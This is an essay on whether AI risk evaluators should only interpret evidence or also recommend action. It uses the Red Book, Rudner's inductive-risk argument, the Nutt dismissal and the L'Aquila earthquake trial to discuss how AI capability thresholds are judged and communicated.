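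People who want to separate interpreting results from recommending action worry that an expert who favours a policy will read the evidence in a way that supports it. They also point out that nobody elected the expert. Their opponents reply that experts make policy judgements whenever they interpret uncertain evidence, so a rule against recommending action makes those judgements harder to see without removing them.

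### The Red Book's distinction

The classic source for the first view is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. American regulators had fought bitterly with industry and campaigners over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and Congress asked for a study of whether to separate the scientific work from the policy decisions. The Red Book distinguishes risk assessment, which uses facts to describe a danger to health, from risk management, which weighs responses along with their costs and politics. It divides assessment into four steps, which carry over to AI fairly well.

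| Step | Question about a chemical | Rough equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Does it cause a particular illness? | Can the model help someone do a particular kind of harm? |
| Dose-response assessment | How does the chance of illness rise with exposure? | How does the chance of harm rise with the amount of help? |
| Exposure assessment | How many people encounter it, and how much of it? | Who can use the model, and with what safeguards? |
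| Risk characterisation | How large is the risk, and how uncertain? | How likely and how severe is the harm, and how uncertain is the estimate? |

Most evaluations of dangerous capabilities cover only the first row, so a body that only reports test results leaves the decision and much of the assessment to others.

The Red Book committee wanted agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessment and management, but it advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation. It found no clear advantage in any one arrangement, expected a separate body to respond more slowly to regulators' needs, and wanted assessors and regulators to keep talking to each other. It also accepted that assessment contains policy choices, which it called "risk assessment policy", because assessors must choose how to fill gaps in the data. The Red Book therefore gives little support to the idea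 that an adviser can supply pure facts and leave every judgement to ministers.

### How sure is sure enough?

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) contains the best-known argument that the separation cannot be complete. Rudner, a philosopher, thought it too easy to point out that scientists have biases, or that they choose their topics according to their interests. Critics could reply that these things happen outside the scientific method. His own argument concerns the method itself:

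1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

Rudner argued that a factory inspector should be much surer before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves the question.

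Suppose a developer's staff must decide whether a model is below a threshold for biological weapons, and they see a 5% chance that it is above. If they were judging the quality of belt buckles, 95% confidence would be plenty. But if the decision means weaker safeguards and a mistake could kill thousands of people, a biosecurity official might reasonably want 99.9%. If the staff write "below the threshold", they have treated a 5% chance of error as tolerable, even if they never thought about it in those terms. Anthropic made a choice of this kind when it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, whether or not anyone put a number on it.

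The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Values in Science* that values may help a scientist decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but may not replace evidence. Under her rule, a developer may demand more proof because its model might help kill people, but may not conclude that the model is harmless because it wants to sell it. Outsiders can't see a scientist's motives, but Douglas suggests watching how the scientist responds to new evidence. If strong new results never change the verdict, either the scientist's values are extreme or the scientist is using them in place of evidence.

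However, her rule doesn't address a developer that honestly believes a delayed launch is almost as bad as a moderately dangerous one. Such a developer could assess the evidence scrupulously and still reach a verdict that most citizens would reject if they knew how it had weighed the two mistakes.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from Rudner's argument. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, he suggested, scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but too low to justify inoculating children. Since the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, the scientist can't know how serious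 a mistake would be.

Whether a model with a 5% chance of being above the threshold needs extra safeguards depends on how much harm a mistaken release could do. If the developer keeps control of the model, a mistaken release might do nine times as much harm as needless safeguards. The cut-off for extra safeguards is then 10%, and the model can be released without them. If anyone can download the model, the ratio might be 99 to 1, which lowers the cut-off to 1%, and the model would need extra safeguards. A tester who reported only "below the threshold" would mislead whoever had to decide about the downloadable model, while reporting the 5% chance would inform both decisions.

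Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. On its own this argument is fairly weak, because a slightly wrong probability usually does less damage than a wrong yes or no. It becomes much stronger if judgements made earlier in the research can change the probability a lot.

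*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a case in which experts interpreted the same evidence differently. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. American regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver at least three times, in 1978, in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven experts who did the 1990 reading could not agree on how to classify some slides, so they took a majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading.

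A pathologist will miss some cancers by calling every borderline slide harmless and raise false alarms by calling them all malignant. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which animals had received them. Douglas concluded that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse. A bigger study would have reduced both kinds of error, but even one with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

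People who grade a model's answers face the same problem. Suppose experts read 200 answers about a dangerous virus and find 12 clearly useful to an attacker and 20 borderline. The rate of dangerous answers is 6% if they treat the borderline ones as harmless and 16% if they count them as dangerous. If the threshold is 10%, how cautious the graders are determines whether the model exceeds it. If a statistician then turned either figure into a probability, the minister who received it would not know that it depended on the graders' choice.

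*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that advisers can keep their own moral views out of their findings by stating their uncertainty more carefully. They could report "6% to 16%, depending on the borderline answers", or give separate results for each assumption. Betz thinks this matters because elected institutions should set a society's goals, and they can't do so if a handful of experts have already built their own moral views into the findings.

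Betz quotes Douglas's reply to this proposal that someone must still decide whether the estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that dismissing a remaining doubt as unimportant is a moral judgement. Advisers could keep widening the range until nobody would dispute it, but a minister can do little with "somewhere between 0% and 60%". They also have to put their findings in a form she can use. One response to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that even the climate panel's authors cannot avoid "translating" their claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientific advisers in particular, partly because of the form in which they must communicate. When Anthropic's staff argued over whether a risk was "very low" or "low", for instance, they had to fit complicated evidence into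 one of two categories, and the choice depended partly on which mistake worried them more.

Betz's argument that the separation can be complete fails, but his method would still be much better than a bare verdict. A minister who reads "6% to 16%" can see that a choice remains and can ask who should make it. Climate scientists seem to face the same tension. In interviews reported in *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant*, IPCC authors endorsed the value-free ideal while holding views about their moral responsibilities that are hard to reconcile with it.

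### Choosing the tolerance for error in advance

Ministers or regulators could decide before the test which mistakes are tolerable. The Red Book committee similarly recommended that federal agencies share "inference guidelines", which fix in advance how assessors should fill a particular gap in the data, with some flexibility for unusual evidence. It also wanted assessors to explain their choices in writing. A guideline for AI might require graders to count borderline answers as dangerous in biology tests but not in tests of ordinary fraud. It might also specify how confident a developer must be before ruling that a model is below a threshold.

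Such rules would also make verdicts more consistent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

Britain's nuclear industry has official numbers for how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year counts as "unacceptable", and one below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". An engineer who calculates a plant's risk therefore doesn't have to decide how much risk its neighbours should accept. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which don't state how much harm is acceptable.

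Copying the nuclear approach would be difficult, because a numerical limit helps only if somebody can estimate the risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm, the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity. It offers a minimum threshold for cyber risk, though the numbers have important uncertainties. For biological risk, it lacks expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of making a weapon, which are a key input. Until those exist, an official limit would leave a lot to the judgment of whoever estimated the risk. AISI's refusal to certify models reflects a similar lack of evidence.

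### Who draws the line between science and policy

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied how American regulators used their advisers. She found that advisers and officials negotiate the line between science and policy case by case, and that both have reasons to care where it falls. When everyone calls an issue scientific, experts decide it and politicians can avoid blame for the outcome, but when everyone calls it political, elected officials decide it and the experts can stay out of trouble.

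One of her cases involved Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 the EPA proposed to ban it, but a panel of scientific advisers judged that the cancer studies were too weak to support the agency's estimate of risk. The EPA dropped the proposal and asked for better studies. The manufacturer withdrew Alar from food crops in 1989 amid a public outcry. The panel's judgment sounded purely scientific, but it also meant that people would go on eating treated apples while the research continued. An adviser more worried about children's health might have found the same studies strong enough.

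In Jasanoff's view, the advisory bodies that worked best left themselves some room to negotiate with the agency over where science ended and policy began, and she did not conclude that officials should enforce that boundary more strictly. These bodies aimed for what she called "serviceable truth", knowledge that meets scientific standards and is good enough to act on without waiting for certainty. Her account helps explain disputes over AI thresholds. When Anthropic changed a threshold from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute", it could present the change as a technical clarification, and a critic could describe it as a decision to accept more risk. Both descriptions are partly right, which is a good reason for regulators to help write the definitions.

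In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke accepts that advisers affect policy and asks which of four roles they should play. A pure scientist publishes findings without considering their use, and a science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. An issue advocate argues for a particular course of action. An honest broker sets out a wide range of options and their likely consequences, and leaves the choice to someone else. Pielke is most critical of "stealth" advocates, who push a policy while claiming only to report the science.

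If a minister asks about a new model with strong hacking skills, an arbiter might tell her how it compares with the previous model, while an advocate might urge her to delay the release. An honest broker would describe what could happen if the company delayed the release, limited access to vetted organisations, released the model with filters or published the weights. A panel that is not allowed to make recommendations could still describe these options and their possible consequences.

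Whoever writes the list of policy options has considerable power, because a minister is unlikely to choose an option that nobody mentions. Pielke thinks a committee with varied members can usually write this list better than an individual can. A developer is poorly placed to write it, since some of the options would stop it from selling its product.

### David Nutt's dismissal

David Nutt, a psychiatrist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. British law requires the council to advise ministers on how to control drugs, so it had to recommend action as well as interpret evidence. In 2008 it advised the government to keep cannabis in Class C, the category with the lightest penalties. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it to Class B, arguing that ministers should err on the side of caution where the harm was in doubt. The government also rejected the council's advice to move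 ecstasy out of Class A.

In a journal article in early 2009, Nutt compared the dangers of ecstasy with those of horse riding, and Smith rebuked him. That October, a research centre published a lecture in which he ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him the next day. Johnson wrote that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

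Rudner's argument explains part of the disagreement. The council and Smith could look at the same uncertain evidence about cannabis and disagree about which mistake would be worse, and Smith, as an elected minister, was entitled to make that judgement. Nutt's ranking also involved judgement. It came from a 2007 study in which experts scored each drug on nine kinds of harm and averaged the scores, and different weights could have changed the order. But Johnson's rule would have required Nutt to stay quiet about his own scientific work when it embarrassed the government, so the public would have heard about the evidence mainly from the people who had rejected his advice.

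Nutt spoke for himself and lost his position, while the policy stayed in place. In March 2010 the government published principles under which its independent advisers are free to discuss their research and ministers should explain publicly why they reject advice. Those principles would help the outside members of an expert panel more than AISI's directors, who work inside a government department and could hardly campaign against its decisions and keep their jobs.

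### The reassurance at L'Aquila

In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician claimed he could predict earthquakes. On 31 March, the national civil protection department brought leading earthquake experts to the city for a meeting. In a phone call that investigators recorded, its head, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public.

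According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi told the meeting that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule one out. Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had already said in a television interview that the scientific community saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he had agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine. The claim about energy was wrong, since small tremors do not make a large one less likely. Most of the scientists left without speaking to the press.

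An earthquake killed 309 people early on 6 April. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. They argued that the seven had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured people who would otherwise have spent the night outdoors, though many foreign reports described the trial as one for failing to predict an earthquake. In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven over 29 of the deaths and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in 2015. In 2016 another court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial.

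"Unlikely" was a defensible assessment, but a family could not decide from it alone whether to sleep in the car. Sleeping outdoors for one night is a minor inconvenience compared with dying in a collapsed house, so even a small probability could justify it, as many residents knew from local custom. De Bernardinis presented a low probability as no danger, and so made the residents' decision for them.

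The experts had kept to the role that the Red Book's admirers might recommend, assessing the risk and leaving the official to speak. But he spoke in their name, and for two years they bore the same criminal blame as he did. Declining to recommend action did not protect them, and it left no expert to correct him on television. AISI or METR could face a milder version of this if a minister or company misstated a finding. Evaluators should therefore insist on the right to correct the record publicly, even if they have no say in the decision.

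### Testing the decision-maker

De Bernardinis's mistake was partly a misunderstanding. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a way to try to detect such mistakes before anyone acts on them. They start from the safety case, the kind of structured argument for which AISI published a template in 2024. A well-made safety case used to be good evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that this is becoming less true because companies are in a hurry and AI can now produce convincing documents that nobody fully understands.

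They propose that whoever makes the decision should also write a "Personal Understanding Statement", which claims that she understands enough to make it. She would have to show that she grasps the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why she is making this decision rather than another. For each, she would demonstrate five abilities:

- reason from the evidence to the conclusion;
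- explain the argument in her own words;
- predict what would happen if something changed;
- challenge the argument by finding weaknesses;
- revise it when new evidence arrives.

In some of the sample tests, an expert changes one fact about the system, and the decision-maker records a prediction before learning the answer. In another, an expert plants an error in the safety case and asks the decision-maker to find it.

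A minister can rely on a specialist for parts she doesn't understand, but she must say that she is doing so and why the specialist deserves her trust. She must also list the gaps in her understanding and note whether the decision depends on each one. She can ignore gaps that don't affect the decision, but for any that do, she has to fill the gap, justify relying on somebody else, or decline to decide.

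Barrett and colleagues tested the method on an invented robotics company that wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. Four team members played the experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for the model, but it covered Google's own use and, by the team's estimate, harms above $1 billion, while the invented company wanted to keep losses under $10 million. The team changed the decision from whether to use the model to whether to invest in better controls first. One list of gaps recorded that the decision-maker did not understand at all where the target of a 1-in-10,000 risk came from, although the decision depended on that target. The safety case did not derive the number, so the gap was in its argument as well as in the decision-maker's understanding.

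Barrett and colleagues designed the tests but have not yet given them to anyone, so there is no evidence that people who pass make better decisions. In several of the sample tests, decision-makers would mark their own answers, which would do little to catch overconfidence. The team also leaves open what should happen when a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a research head, who relies on the engineers.

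A test of this kind would probably have helped in L'Aquila. A seismologist who asked De Bernardinis to explain the risk before his interview would have quickly caught the error about energy. It would have made little difference in Nutt's case, because Smith could have answered every question about cannabis correctly and still preferred caution. The tests check whether a decision-maker understands the evidence, and she can still weigh the consequences differently from her advisers.

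It would be hard to find someone willing to fail a minister on a test. AISI could more easily ask her, at the end of a briefing, what she would do differently if the model's weights became public, and record her answer. If she said nothing would change because the model was "below the threshold", the staff would know to repeat the part of the briefing about what the threshold means.
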